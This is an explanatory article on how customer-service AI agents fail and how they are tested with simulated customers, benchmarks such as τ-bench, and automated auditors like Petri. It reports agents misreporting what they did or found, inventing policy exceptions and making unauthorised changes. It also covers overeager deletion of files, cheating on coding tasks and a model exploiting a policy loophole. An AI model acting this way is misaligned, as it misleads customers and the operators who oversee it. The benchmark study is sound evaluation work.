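The same event can have a different name in each taxonomy. If an agent shows a customer the name of an internal variable, this counts as leaked code in Maiorano's list, a broken rule in PRISM's, and information useful to an attacker in Microsoft's.

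| Taxonomy | What a label describes | Evidence behind the list | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Visible symptom: a departure from the procedure | 35 enterprise agents | Repairing system prompts |
| Maiorano | Visible symptom, mostly as the customer sees it | Simulated customers of one product | Deciding whether to release a new version |
| MAST | Visible symptom, grouped by the part of the system at fault | More than 200 runs of seven agent systems | Debugging teams of agents |
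| AgentRx | Cause: the first failure the agent never recovered from | 170 failed runs | Finding the decisive step |
| TRACE | Missing ability | About 10,000 runs on four benchmarks | Guiding training |
| Microsoft | Harm | Attacks by its own testers, and interviews | Planning defences |

### One conversation, three answers

Suppose a customer of the four-rule airline bought a basic economy ticket last week. She writes that her father is having surgery and asks to fly on Thursday instead of Saturday.

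1. The agent looks up the booking and sees that the fare is basic economy.
2. It tells her that the airline allows one free change in a medical emergency. The airline has no such rule.
3. It changes the flight, and the tool accepts the change.
4. She thanks the agent and leaves.

PRISM classifies this failure as a broken rule because the agent ignored the ban on changing basic economy bookings. Under AgentRx, it counts as invented information because the earliest failure the agent never corrected was the exception it made up in step 2, which led to the forbidden change.

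Maiorano's list also includes invented information, but Maiorano labels only failed conversations, and this one might pass because the customer got exactly what she wanted. A conversation passes if a grading model gives it at least 3 out of 5 overall and at least 2 out of 5 for achieving the customer's goal.

The labels also suggest different repairs. An operator that labels the failure "broken rule" might add a check in code, which would have blocked the forbidden flight change but not the false promise. One that labels it "invented information" might compare the agent's replies with the written policy before sending them. *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends initially labeling only the first failure in a transcript. That saves time and often leads to the cause, but an operator that stopped there would record the false promise and miss the flight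 change.

### Do different taxonomies agree?

Few studies have applied two taxonomies to the same failures. Li and colleagues matched their 65 failure types to MAST's 14 modes. Types with no counterpart in MAST accounted for 63% of the failures they had collected from software projects on GitHub and 67% of those from research papers. Much of this is probably due to a difference in scope, since their list includes faults in external services and infrastructure. The matching is also uncertain, because it agreed with their case-by-case judgments on only 36 of 50 failures.

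Classes can overlap even within one list, so adding up the labels can count one failure twice. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from TRAIL, a collection of agent transcripts with expert labels. One step, in which an agent skipped its tools and answered directly, received both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" on the same evidence.

Similar percentages can also be misleading. Misinterpretation made up 33.3% of failures in *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study of 194 conversations with real users. Pursuing the wrong goal made up 31% in Maiorano's tests, and missing customer information made up 33.3% in AgentRx's shop conversations. These three classes cover different things, so the figures don't show that misunderstandings cause a third of all failures. Maiorano's class includes a case where a customer asked the agent to change a setting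 and it told her where to change it herself. AgentRx's includes requests that no agent could have completed without more information.

In several settings, agents often fail because they misunderstand the request. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, a grading model found faults in 6,961 failed runs. The agents mostly misread the request or made mistakes in carrying out the required steps, and seldom failed because they ignored the customer's feelings.

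### Improvisation that breaks no written rule

Suppose the agent had instead upgraded the customer to a higher cabin class, changed her flight and then downgraded the booking again. The airline might well disapprove, but no written rule clearly forbids any of these steps. PRISM has no class for this because the agent skipped no steps, did nothing out of order and broke no explicit rule. AgentRx's class for failing to follow instructions includes unplanned extra actions, but only if they violate the plan, the policy or another constraint. Maiorano's procedure would probably pass the conversation because the customer achieved her goal.

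Some taxonomies cover agents that take too much initiative. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) has a class for "boundary violations", in which an agent does something the user didn't request or involves people or matters the request didn't cover. This class accounts for 261 of 695 cases. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) formally defines an action as overeager if the user's instructions don't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it changes something or reads sensitive data. In one example, a user asked Claude Code to clean up a folder, and it deleted the only copy of some passwords along with the rubbish, but the automatic test counted the task as a success.

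*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has grading instructions that separate actions the user requested from necessary side effects, expansions of the task and silent assumptions. An expansion is excused if the user approves it during the session.

That exception is reasonable when the user owns the files, but it doesn't suit customer service, because a customer who welcomes a free upgrade has no authority to grant it. An operator could keep these classes and replace "what the user authorised" with "what the operator would have allowed". The operator would also have to add promises, since the formal definition covers only actions that change or read something.

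Some unapproved behaviour, such as the conflicting decisions on ambiguous returns, shows up only when a grader compares conversations. Microsoft's taxonomy covers such behaviour. One of its examples of a safety failure is a system that gives users different quality of service without being instructed to.

### Failures that are not on the list

When a failure fits no class on a fixed list, an annotator can choose the nearest class or leave the failure out, and either choice distorts the counts. Chaitanya and Gundakaram say PRISM's four classes cover most of the regressions they saw in production. But their breakdown of initial failures has no "other" row and adds up to 100%, so readers can't tell whether every failure fitted a class.

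The developers of MAST have since argued that no fixed list of failure classes can be enough. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, present AdaMAST, which uses language models to build a separate list from each system's own transcripts. They compared the lists for six domains in pairs, dividing the number of classes shared by two lists by the total number of distinct classes across them. The average was 0.14, which is about what two lists of 14 classes each would score if they shared three or four.

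The overlap is low partly by design, because AdaMAST looks for failures specific to a domain or an agent's role. Agreement with expert labels on TRAIL is better evidence, and there AdaMAST's list reached a kappa of 0.682, compared with 0.516 for TRAIL's own hand-written list. But MAST's fixed list did equally well in some of the tests that used a taxonomy to improve agents. An operator with its own list also can't easily compare its results with anyone else's.

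An operator can get some of the same benefit by adding a "none of these" class and reading its contents regularly. Pitre and colleagues did something similar when they built their taxonomy. They left labels that fitted badly unassigned, grouped them by similarity, and checked each group for a new class. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) has a language model name and define the error shared by a group of dialogues. A person still has to decide whether the operator would object to that error.

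The operator should also keep this classification separate from the failure rate. If graders decide whether a conversation contains unapproved behaviour before they look for a class, they will still count behaviour that fits no class. Counting every labelled error as a failure would overstate the rate. Pitre and colleagues applied their taxonomy to 500 debates that had ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

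## Testing agents with simulated customers

To measure how often an agent fails before it serves real customers, an operator needs hundreds of test conversations. Operators often get these by using a *simulated customer*, a language model that plays the customer, as Yao and colleagues did in τ-bench, their test with the invented airline and shop. In 2024, one conversation in the shop cost only about 61 cents, 38 for the agent and 23 for the simulated customer. The scores depend on a scoring program, an answer key and the simulated customer, any of which can be wrong.

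### One test from start to finish

Each task starts with an instruction that only the simulated customer can read. In one of the 115 shop tasks, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She must mention both requests together. If the shop allows only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also described as in debt, sad and "very brief".

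The agent receives the shop's policy and 15 tools, 7 of which can change the database. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei, the simulated customer, can't get both a return and an exchange on the same order. The agent can't see Mei's instruction, and she can't see the agent's tool calls.

In a successful conversation, the agent identifies Mei, looks up her order and explains that it can process either the bottle return, which saves $54.04, or the exchange, which saves $41.64, but not both. Mei chooses the return, the agent asks her to confirm, and then it calls the return tool. When she has nothing more to ask, the simulated customer writes a stop signal that ends the conversation.

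A program then computes the score:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database matches the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, in this case "54.04" and "41.64". Each is otherwise 0. The agent may phrase its replies however it likes and look things up in any order. But if it returned the bottle without mentioning the $41.64, it would score 0.

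This kind of scoring requires every task to have exactly one correct ending. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, checked the tasks with low success rates, and rewrote instructions that allowed more than one outcome. Mei's preference for the larger saving determines which request the agent should carry out. The requirement also excludes requests with several defensible outcomes, such as returning headphones that a customer has tried once.

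### Scores since 2024

In 2024, gpt-4o completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks, the best result of the 12 models tested. Yao and colleagues read 40 of its failed shop conversations and attributed 4 of the failures to mistakes in the simulated customer's instructions. In just over half of the other 36, the agent gave the customer wrong information or called a suitable tool with the wrong details. In a quarter of the 36, it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in the rest it handled only part of the request.

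Yao and colleagues developed the test at Sierra, a company that deploys customer-service agents. In June 2025 Sierra released τ²-bench, which added telecom tasks in which the agent guides a customer through troubleshooting and the customer can also act. In March 2026 Sierra announced a third version, with banking tasks, voice calls and corrections to the older tasks (*τ³-Bench*, 2026). Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks across the four domains.

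Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that by spring 2026, the best text agents completed about 85% of the older kinds of task. The completion rate for voice agents rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Voice agents often failed because they misheard a name or an email address and so couldn't identify the caller.

The banking tasks are much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) made agents search 698 documents for the bank's products, rules and some of the tools. The best agent, based on GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when agents had the necessary documents in their context, the best score was only 39.7%. Some agents took the customer's word for things they could have checked. In one task, the customer claimed that the bank had approved all disputes, and many agents paid out the credits although the system showed that one dispute was still under review. A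 later page, Sierra's *𝜏-Knowledge*, reports about 63 percentage points of room for improvement, which implies a best score of about 37%. Developers have since released stronger models.

### Two agents with the same average

To tell an unreliable agent from one that always fails the same requests, Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is:

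C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 70 ways to choose four runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 0.32, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

The measure differs from the older pass@k, the chance that *at least one* of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate several solutions, test them and keep one that works, but not airline customer service, where the customer gets only one conversation.

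Two agents can both succeed 75% of the time but differ in pass^4, the probability of succeeding on all four attempts at a task. If an agent has a 75% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. If it always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^4 is 0.75.

If customers bring all tasks equally often, both agents fail a quarter of requests. The agent with the higher pass^4 therefore doesn't fail less often, but its failures are easier to find. Running each task once reveals everything this predictable agent can't do, and the operator can send those requests to a human. The erratic agent can fail any task, yet it would pass all four runs on 32% of them.

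Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that GPT-5 completed 79% of the shop conversations and had a pass^4 of 58%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^4 would have been about 39%. On the banking tasks, one GPT-5.2 agent averaged 24.7% and had a pass^4 of 13.4%, where equal chances would have given 0.4%. These drops from the average to pass^4, which researchers often call a collapse in reliability, are real. But they are much smaller than they would be if the agent were equally likely to fail on every task, so a good part of the failures come from particular tasks.

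### What the final database doesn't show

An agent can leave the database in the expected state after misleading the customer or breaking a rule on the way. Cao and colleagues call this a *corrupt success*. They ran three models four times on each τ-bench task and had GPT-5 check every conversation against the policy and the tool results. To count as a clean success, the agent had to meet six conditions:

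- its actions followed the policy
- its statements about the policy were correct
- it did what it said it had done
- it reported prices, times and other data correctly
- it respected the customer's stated wishes
- it answered the customer's questions

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes broke at least one condition.

| Model | Shop: all successes | Shop: clean successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean successes |
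|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the retail tasks by the usual measure, but lower when corrupt successes were excluded. No model's pass^4 exceeded 24% when only clean successes were counted.

In one airline conversation, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded more compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member. It then transferred her to a human with a summary that began "Gold member". The task required only the lookup and an unchanged database, so the agent got full marks. A human who trusted the summary might have paid her compensation she wasn't owed.

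In another conversation, Kimi moved a customer to the right flights but told him the second one left at 5 p.m., although the tool result gave 11 p.m. Kimi also told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that isn't in the policy. An operator would count all of these as unapproved behaviour, but the airline's automatic score missed them because the agents had put nothing wrong in the database.

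Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes that GPT-5 had flagged on the airline tasks and confirmed about 95% of them. This supports the existence of the problem, but its size is less certain. The check covered only flagged conversations, so it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, including in its own conversations as an agent. The count also gives every violation the same weight. One of Kimi's listed errors was that it said customers can't modify basic economy bookings but didn't mention the upgrade exception.

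The automatic score can also penalise good service. In one airline task, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a basic economy ticket. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new booking instead. The customer accepted, but included the signal to end the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking and passed the task. If it had made the booking, which was legitimate, it would have failed, because the answer key allowed no change to the database.

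*SABER* (2025) found that, for the strongest models, each extra departure from the expected steps in an action that changes the database cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. Departures in other actions had little or no effect. This is partly because the test's score depends on the database, which a lookup can't change, so the result doesn't show that mistakes in what an agent reads or tells the customer are harmless.

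One alternative is to have the customer rate the agent. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks and rate the agent afterwards. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. These ratings are useful, but they can't replace a check against the policy, because customers are often happy when an agent breaks a rule for them.

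### Errors in the answer key

Some agents have failed τ-bench tasks because the expected answer was wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* leaderboard lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to break the policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel. Some tasks are ambiguous, and some ask for actions on dates that have already passed.

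Princeton also publishes scores for the remaining 26 tasks. The highest is 83.1%, compared with 58.8% on all 50. If the same agent earned both scores, it passed about a third of the 24 faulty tasks. The cleaned set is more trustworthy, but with so few tasks, each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the score.

Anthropic repaired the airline tasks in τ²-bench instead of removing them, and tested three of its models on both versions.

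| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The errors lowered every model's score and also changed the gaps between models. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored equally well on the original tasks but were 10 points apart on the corrected ones. Opus 4.1 went from 7 points behind Sonnet 4.5 to level with it.

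Anthropic recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models or measure how well they follow a policy. It submitted corrections to the test's maintainers, whose τ³-bench includes fixes from Anthropic and from an audit by Amazon. Anthropic has an interest in corrections that raise its own models' scores, and some of its corrections concern the loophole that Opus 4.5 found in the airline policy.

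The repaired version may still have weaknesses. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), IBM researchers had two models rate how well each of the 50 τ³ airline tasks fitted its expected behaviour and the policy. The average ratings were only 3.5 to 5.3 out of 10, about as low as for tasks written by small, weak models. The low ratings aren't strong evidence of wrong answers, because the τ³ answer keys usually give only the final outcome, and the rating models may have marked them down for leaving out the steps.

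Koren and colleagues also found that 31% or 46% of the policy's rules, depending on the rating model, conflicted with the customer's situation or request in at least three tasks. This matters more to an operator than their other finding, because an agent could score well on the airline tasks when more than half of the rules had hardly been tested.

### Does the simulated customer follow its instructions?

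A simulated customer can spoil a test by forgetting its goal or inventing a booking number. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed airline conversations for each of four ways of running the customer model, and attributed no more than 4% of the failures to the customer. Shi and colleagues checked successful conversations as well as failed ones, taking two for each of their 97 banking tasks. Two annotators with customer service experience labelled every customer message. Only 4 of the 194 conversations contained a customer error that could have made a correct agent fail.

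The simulated customer's error rate of about 2% hardly matters on the banking tasks, where agents fail three quarters of the time, but it matters much more when agents rarely fail. Opus 4.5 failed only 1.8% of the τ²-bench telecom tasks, and Shi and colleagues report that the customer model made critical errors there about as often as in banking, so many of those failures might not be the agent's fault. If an operator were looking for a fault that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, a 2% error rate would spoil about 200 conversations for every real failure, and someone would have to read the failed conversations before counting them.

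*UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated customers separately from the agents they talk to, and the most common kind of customer failure barely affects the agent's score. In one example, the customer gives its phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent then passes without asking for anything, even though the task was designed to test whether it asks for the right information.

### Does it behave like a real customer?

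A simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still be easier for an agent to serve than a real person. Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 people with 31 simulated customers, using the same tasks and the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

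Differences in how people and GPT-4o wrote may explain this. People sent short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15%, compared with 49%. Simulated customers also gave more details at once and complained less when something went wrong. A typical person might open with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a model supplies the full name, email address, order number and date. Customers like the one in the Denver example, who didn't specify which flight she meant, would be rarer in such a test than in real life.

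Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not consistently better at simulating customers. They combined behaviour, ratings and success rates into an index of similarity to people. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated customer scored 76.0. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how people differ from models, it became more humanlike in some respects, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

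*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent with simulated customers and with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that simulated the customer raised the agent's success rate in the shop from 67.0% to 75.9%. The comparison with people used 18 tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed in all five.

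The agent's average success rate on these tasks was 50% with the simulated customer and 45.2% with American participants. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated rate was almost exact for the first group and more than 10 points too high for the second. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4% respectively. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites another study, by Chen, in which simulated customers also understated the differences between real groups.

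Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Part of the first gap probably comes from how they chose the tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and would then do better on average in new runs, even with the same simulated customer.

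A further weakness of both studies is that the people were acting. Someone reading Mei Davis's instruction may forget to ask about the second amount, and the agent then fails the task without doing anything wrong. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with models, and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with models. Real customers have no hidden instruction to forget, so some of the gap between people and models may reflect how carefully each follows a script. That would make the simulated customers look more misleading than they are.

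The 40% is ten times the highest share that Yao and colleagues blamed on the customer. The studies used different tasks and customer models, and they may also have judged blame differently. If an agent recommends the wrong lamp and the customer accepts it without checking, either could be blamed. Yao and colleagues argue that agents should cope with such customers.

Evidence from outside customer service is mixed. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated users with people who had talked to chatbots for their own purposes rather than playing a role. The simulated users were again wordier, more positive and more easily satisfied. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators saw pairs of coding sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But a simulated user who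 looks real to a reader may still be easier for an agent to deal with.

Models trained on real users' messages are improving quickly. The older ones that Zhou and colleagues tested followed instructions so poorly that agents did worse with them than with people. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that UserLM-2.0, a newer one, conveyed 88.0% of the required information, compared with 96.0% for real users. It passed a test of naturalness in 71.8% of conversations, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the general-purpose models told to play a user, passed in 10.2%.

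Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tests with simulated customers, then having people play the customers in a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from every domain. The developer can then check whether the same agent still scores higher. The ranking may change even if both agents faced the same simulated customers. An agent that asks good questions has little advantage when every simulated customer volunteers the answers, but it could do much better with real customers.

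## Generating test situations that nobody wrote down

A simulated customer tests an agent only on situations that somebody has written. If an airline writes 200 of them and its agent handles every one, the airline has learned little about how the agent will handle other situations. Researchers have therefore built programs that generate new ones. Some programs change the customer, some search for customers the agent handles badly, and some look for the point where a rule stops applying.

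### Why a fixed list overstates reliability

Operators tend to tune their prompts to the tests they have. PRISM, the prompt-repair system of Chaitanya and Gundakaram, does this automatically. After each failed test, a model rewrites the part of the prompt responsible, until every test passes or the system reaches its limit, which is ten rounds by default. The system then runs the same tests every day. The "99% production reliability" reported for the 35 agents is the share of these daily runs without a failure. It shows that the prompts kept passing the tests used to tune them, which helps an operator notice a change in the underlying model. It doesn't measure how often real conversations went well.

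People who write tests tend to imagine the same cases as the people who wrote the policy. Whoever wrote the airline's 24-hour rule was probably thinking of a customer who changes her mind the same evening, and a tester who reads the rule will think of her too. Both are less likely to think of a customer who asks for a free cancellation after his flight has left, and a model that writes tests from the rule will probably miss that case too.

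### Changing the customer

An old task can become a new situation when a different kind of customer brings it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, tried this on 132 customer-service cases, each with a written policy, facts about the customer, prepared tool results and a correct outcome. For each case, they did the following:

1. Have the agent answer the customer's opening message.
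2. Copy the conversation at that point and continue it with a neutral customer and with eight others, who each have one distinctive trait. One gives up early, for example, and another wants the reason for every decision.
3. Stop when the customer leaves or the agent has sent 24 messages.
4. Check by fixed rules whether the agent made the right decision, looked up everything the policy requires and ended the case correctly.

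The output is the change in completed cases for each trait, compared with the neutral customer. Including two extra neutral runs per case, each of 20 models had 1,452 conversations.

In a pilot with one model, the customer's behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy let the agent pass a refused request to a manager. Deng and colleagues therefore favoured such cases, and kept the eight customer traits that had lowered completion or left the customer's needs unmet. Because of this selection, the main results probably overstate how much a customer's manner matters in general. The pilot suggests that operators should first try different kinds of customer on rules that allow an exception, an appeal or a handover.

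The 14 models with full transcripts completed 72.5% of cases with the neutral customer. Completion fell by 7.2 percentage points with the customer who gives up early and by 7.5 with the one who wants reasons. The agents' decisions hardly changed, but they ended the conversations differently. Some policies require the agent to take a callback number and notify a manager after a refusal. The customer who gives up early says "never mind" before the agent has done either, and completion of those cases fell from 71.6% to 47.7%. The customer who wants reasons stays after the agent has approved the request and asks why the problem occurred. Most agents couldn't see a cause and offered to bring in a manager, so 31.2% of these approved cases ended in a needless handover, compared with 3.8% for the neutral customer.

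Not every operator would count these endings as unapproved behaviour. An airline may not mind an unfinished handover if the customer no longer wants it. For a single model, the effect of each trait is also uncertain by about 6 points either way.

### Evolving more difficult customers

Eight handwritten customers are still a fixed list. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, present TIPER, a program that writes new ones to suit a particular agent. Its inputs are the agent, a model to play the customer, an ordinary persona (a description of how the customer behaves), and three separate sets of tasks, for searching, ranking and final testing. Each round goes as follows:

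1. Pick a persona from the current collection and run it on a few search tasks.
2. Have another model read the conversations, look for a weakness in the agent and rewrite the persona to expose it.
3. Send the new persona back for revision if it is unclear, refers to one particular task or nearly repeats an earlier one.
4. Run it on the same search tasks. If the agent does worse than with the original persona, run it on the ranking tasks too.
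5. Reject it if too many of the resulting failures involve a customer who departed from the task.
6. Otherwise add it to the collection, and remove any persona that another one beats. One persona beats another if the agent does no better with it on any ranking task and worse on at least one.

The output is the persona with the lowest average agent score on the ranking tasks. Step 6 preserves specialized personas, so it can keep both one that causes trouble only with refunds and another that does so only with seat changes.

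Step 5 is necessary because the easiest way to make an agent fail is to make its task impossible, for example by having the customer invent a booking number. A search that rewards failure would favour such customers. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, an earlier test that varied customers' traits, and found simulator errors this serious in 28.0% of them.

On airline tasks kept out of the search, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 86.7% with the ordinary simulated customer to 76.7% with the evolved one, and on telecom tasks it fell from 81.5% to 56.2%. The researchers repeated the search for seven agents in four domains, and success fell in all 28 combinations, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. People reviewed 150 of the failures that had passed the automatic checks and found an identifiable agent error in 143.

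The telecom persona lowered GPT-5.4's success by 25.3 points with step 5 and by only 10.5 points without it. The final scores exclude conversations in which the customer broke the task, so a search without this check probably spends many rounds on tricks that don't count.

In the tests that include the airline, the evolved customers most often gave little information, added requests one at a time or asked for a single step. They were not especially hostile. Agents often responded by trusting what the customer reported without checking it. The size of the effect depends heavily on which model plays the customer. When two other models played the same telecom persona, GPT-5.4's success fell by only 4.3 and 4.9 points.

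### Testing both sides of a rule

A persona changes how a customer behaves, but many edge cases depend on the facts of the request. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generates tests around *boundaries*. A boundary divides customers' requests into two groups, called its sides, that the agent must handle differently. For example, the airline's 24-hour rule creates a boundary because the agent cancels bookings made within the last 24 hours free of charge but hands requests to cancel older ones to a human.

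The tester needs no access to the agent beyond being able to talk to it and reset it. The method also uses a catalogue of 91 instructions for altering a test, such as leaving out a required piece of information.

1. Hold exploratory conversations with the agent (24 per domain in the experiments).
2. Extract statements from its replies, each with one condition and the behaviour that follows. "I can cancel this for free because you booked less than 24 hours ago" yields one such statement.
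3. Write a plain test for each statement, run it and have a model judge the result.
4. Pick the statement least similar to those already used for altered tests, and pick an instruction. Have a model write the altered test if the instruction applies, then run and judge it.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are enough tests or the budget runs out.

The output is a set of tests with verdicts. In one experiment there were 126 statements, which made 11,466 possible pairs with the instructions, far too many to try. Step 4 therefore picks the instruction k with the highest score:

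score(k) = q(θₖ) · q(μₖ) · γ^mₖ

Here θₖ is the probability that the instruction applies, and μₖ is the average result of the tests it produces, scored 1 for a pass, 0.5 for an unclear result and 0 for a failure. The function q gives an optimistic estimate of each, so that instructions with few trials can still be selected. mₖ is the number of earlier attempts, and γ was set to 0.5, so each attempt halved the score.

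This formula favours instructions whose tests the agent passes, even though the aim is to find faults. Lin and colleagues chose it because a failed test may itself be wrong. The altered tests still produced 10 of the 12 failures in which an expert confirmed a fault in the original agents.

For the 24-hour rule, the method might produce tests like these invented ones:

| Situation | Correct behaviour |
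|---|---|
| The customer booked 23 hours ago | Cancel free of charge |
| The customer booked 25 hours ago | Hand over to a human |
| The customer booked 25 hours ago but says it was 23 | Hand over to a human |
| The customer has one booking from 23 hours ago and one from 25, and wants to cancel both | Cancel the newer one and hand over the other |
| The customer asks after 23 hours and 50 minutes, and confirms 20 minutes later | The rule doesn't settle this |

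The airline needs both tests to see whether the agent applies the limit, because an agent that cancels everything passes the first and one that hands every request to a human passes the second. In the last row, the airline has to decide whether the time of the request or of the confirmation counts before anyone can grade the agent. It also has to hold the agent's clock at a set time during testing, because a booking made 23 hours ago crosses the limit an hour later.

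If the agent consistently tells customers that the limit is 48 hours, tests based on statements from its own replies will treat 48 hours as correct, even if its policy sets a different limit. Lin and colleagues assume that the agent follows its policy in most conversations. An operator has the policy and can check each statement against it.

Someone should also check the generated tests. In four domains, 62.7% to 83.3% were valid boundary tests whose correct answer came from the agent's own instructions, tools or documents. The same kind of check on AgentEval, an earlier generator, gave 47.7% to 68.1%.

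### Auditors that invent the scenario

Automated auditing tools leave even more of the work to a model. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A person writes a short seed instruction, and an *auditor* model invents a scenario to fit, including the user's messages, the tools and their outputs. The auditor can normally also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, 2026). Another model scores the transcript.

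Petri's developers built it to look for tendencies such as deception and flattery, not breaches of an airline's policy. In one recent result, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had regressed slightly on overall misaligned behaviour. To test for policy breaches, an airline could write a seed such as "play a customer who booked about a day ago and find out whether the agent keeps to the 24-hour limit".

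*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool to Petri that takes one behaviour, generates many scenarios for it, and measures how often and how severely the behaviour appears. Petri's third version includes this tool.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so developers have tried to make the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code to work from. In scenarios that tempted a model to cheat at its task, a judging model then mistook the invented transcript for the real one in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6% without those materials.

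Such choices can change the results a lot. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to measure how readily models cheat on coding tasks they can't complete honestly. Each average below comes from 20 conversations with Grok 4.5, scored from 1 (no cheating) to 10.

| Auditor | No extra material | With real code | With records of Grok 4.5 on a related test |
|---|---|---|---|
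| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The records came with a short summary of the related test, and the summary alone produced most of the increase. It probably helped the auditor find ways to set up the temptation. The real code may have limited the situations the auditor came up with, or the more realistic setting may have made cheating less likely. Slater and colleagues did not separate these explanations, and they found no consistent effect on the two other behaviours they measured. They recommend trying several auditor models before relying on a result.

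### Holding situations back and judging coverage

A search through many personas will turn up some that look difficult only by chance. Suppose an agent has an 80% success rate with each of 20 personas, and an operator tests each persona in 50 conversations. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 69% on average, even though no persona is harder than the others. If the operator tests the lowest-scoring persona again on new tasks, its score will tend to return to 80%. This is why Xie and colleagues kept their final tasks out of both the search and the ranking.

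Operators need the same separation when they repair an agent. If they have used the 25-hour case to improve the prompt, a 26-hour case is hardly a new situation. Holding back whole groups of tests, such as everything involving departed flights, is better than picking individual tests at random. The final test should also use a different model as the customer, since the telecom persona had much less effect when another model played it. Once the operator changes the prompt in response to a failure in the final test, that test's situations are part of the tuned list, and the next final test needs others.

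Coverage is harder to judge because nobody has a list of all possible situations. An operator can at least count the boundaries that its tests reach, and how many new ones each batch adds. The airline tests of Lin and colleagues covered 75 boundaries, but both sides of only 13. The first 150 tests, which were plain, covered 62 boundaries, and 150 altered ones added 13. For the bank, 150 plain tests covered 101 boundaries and 150 altered ones added 46, so more banking tests would probably have reached more boundaries.

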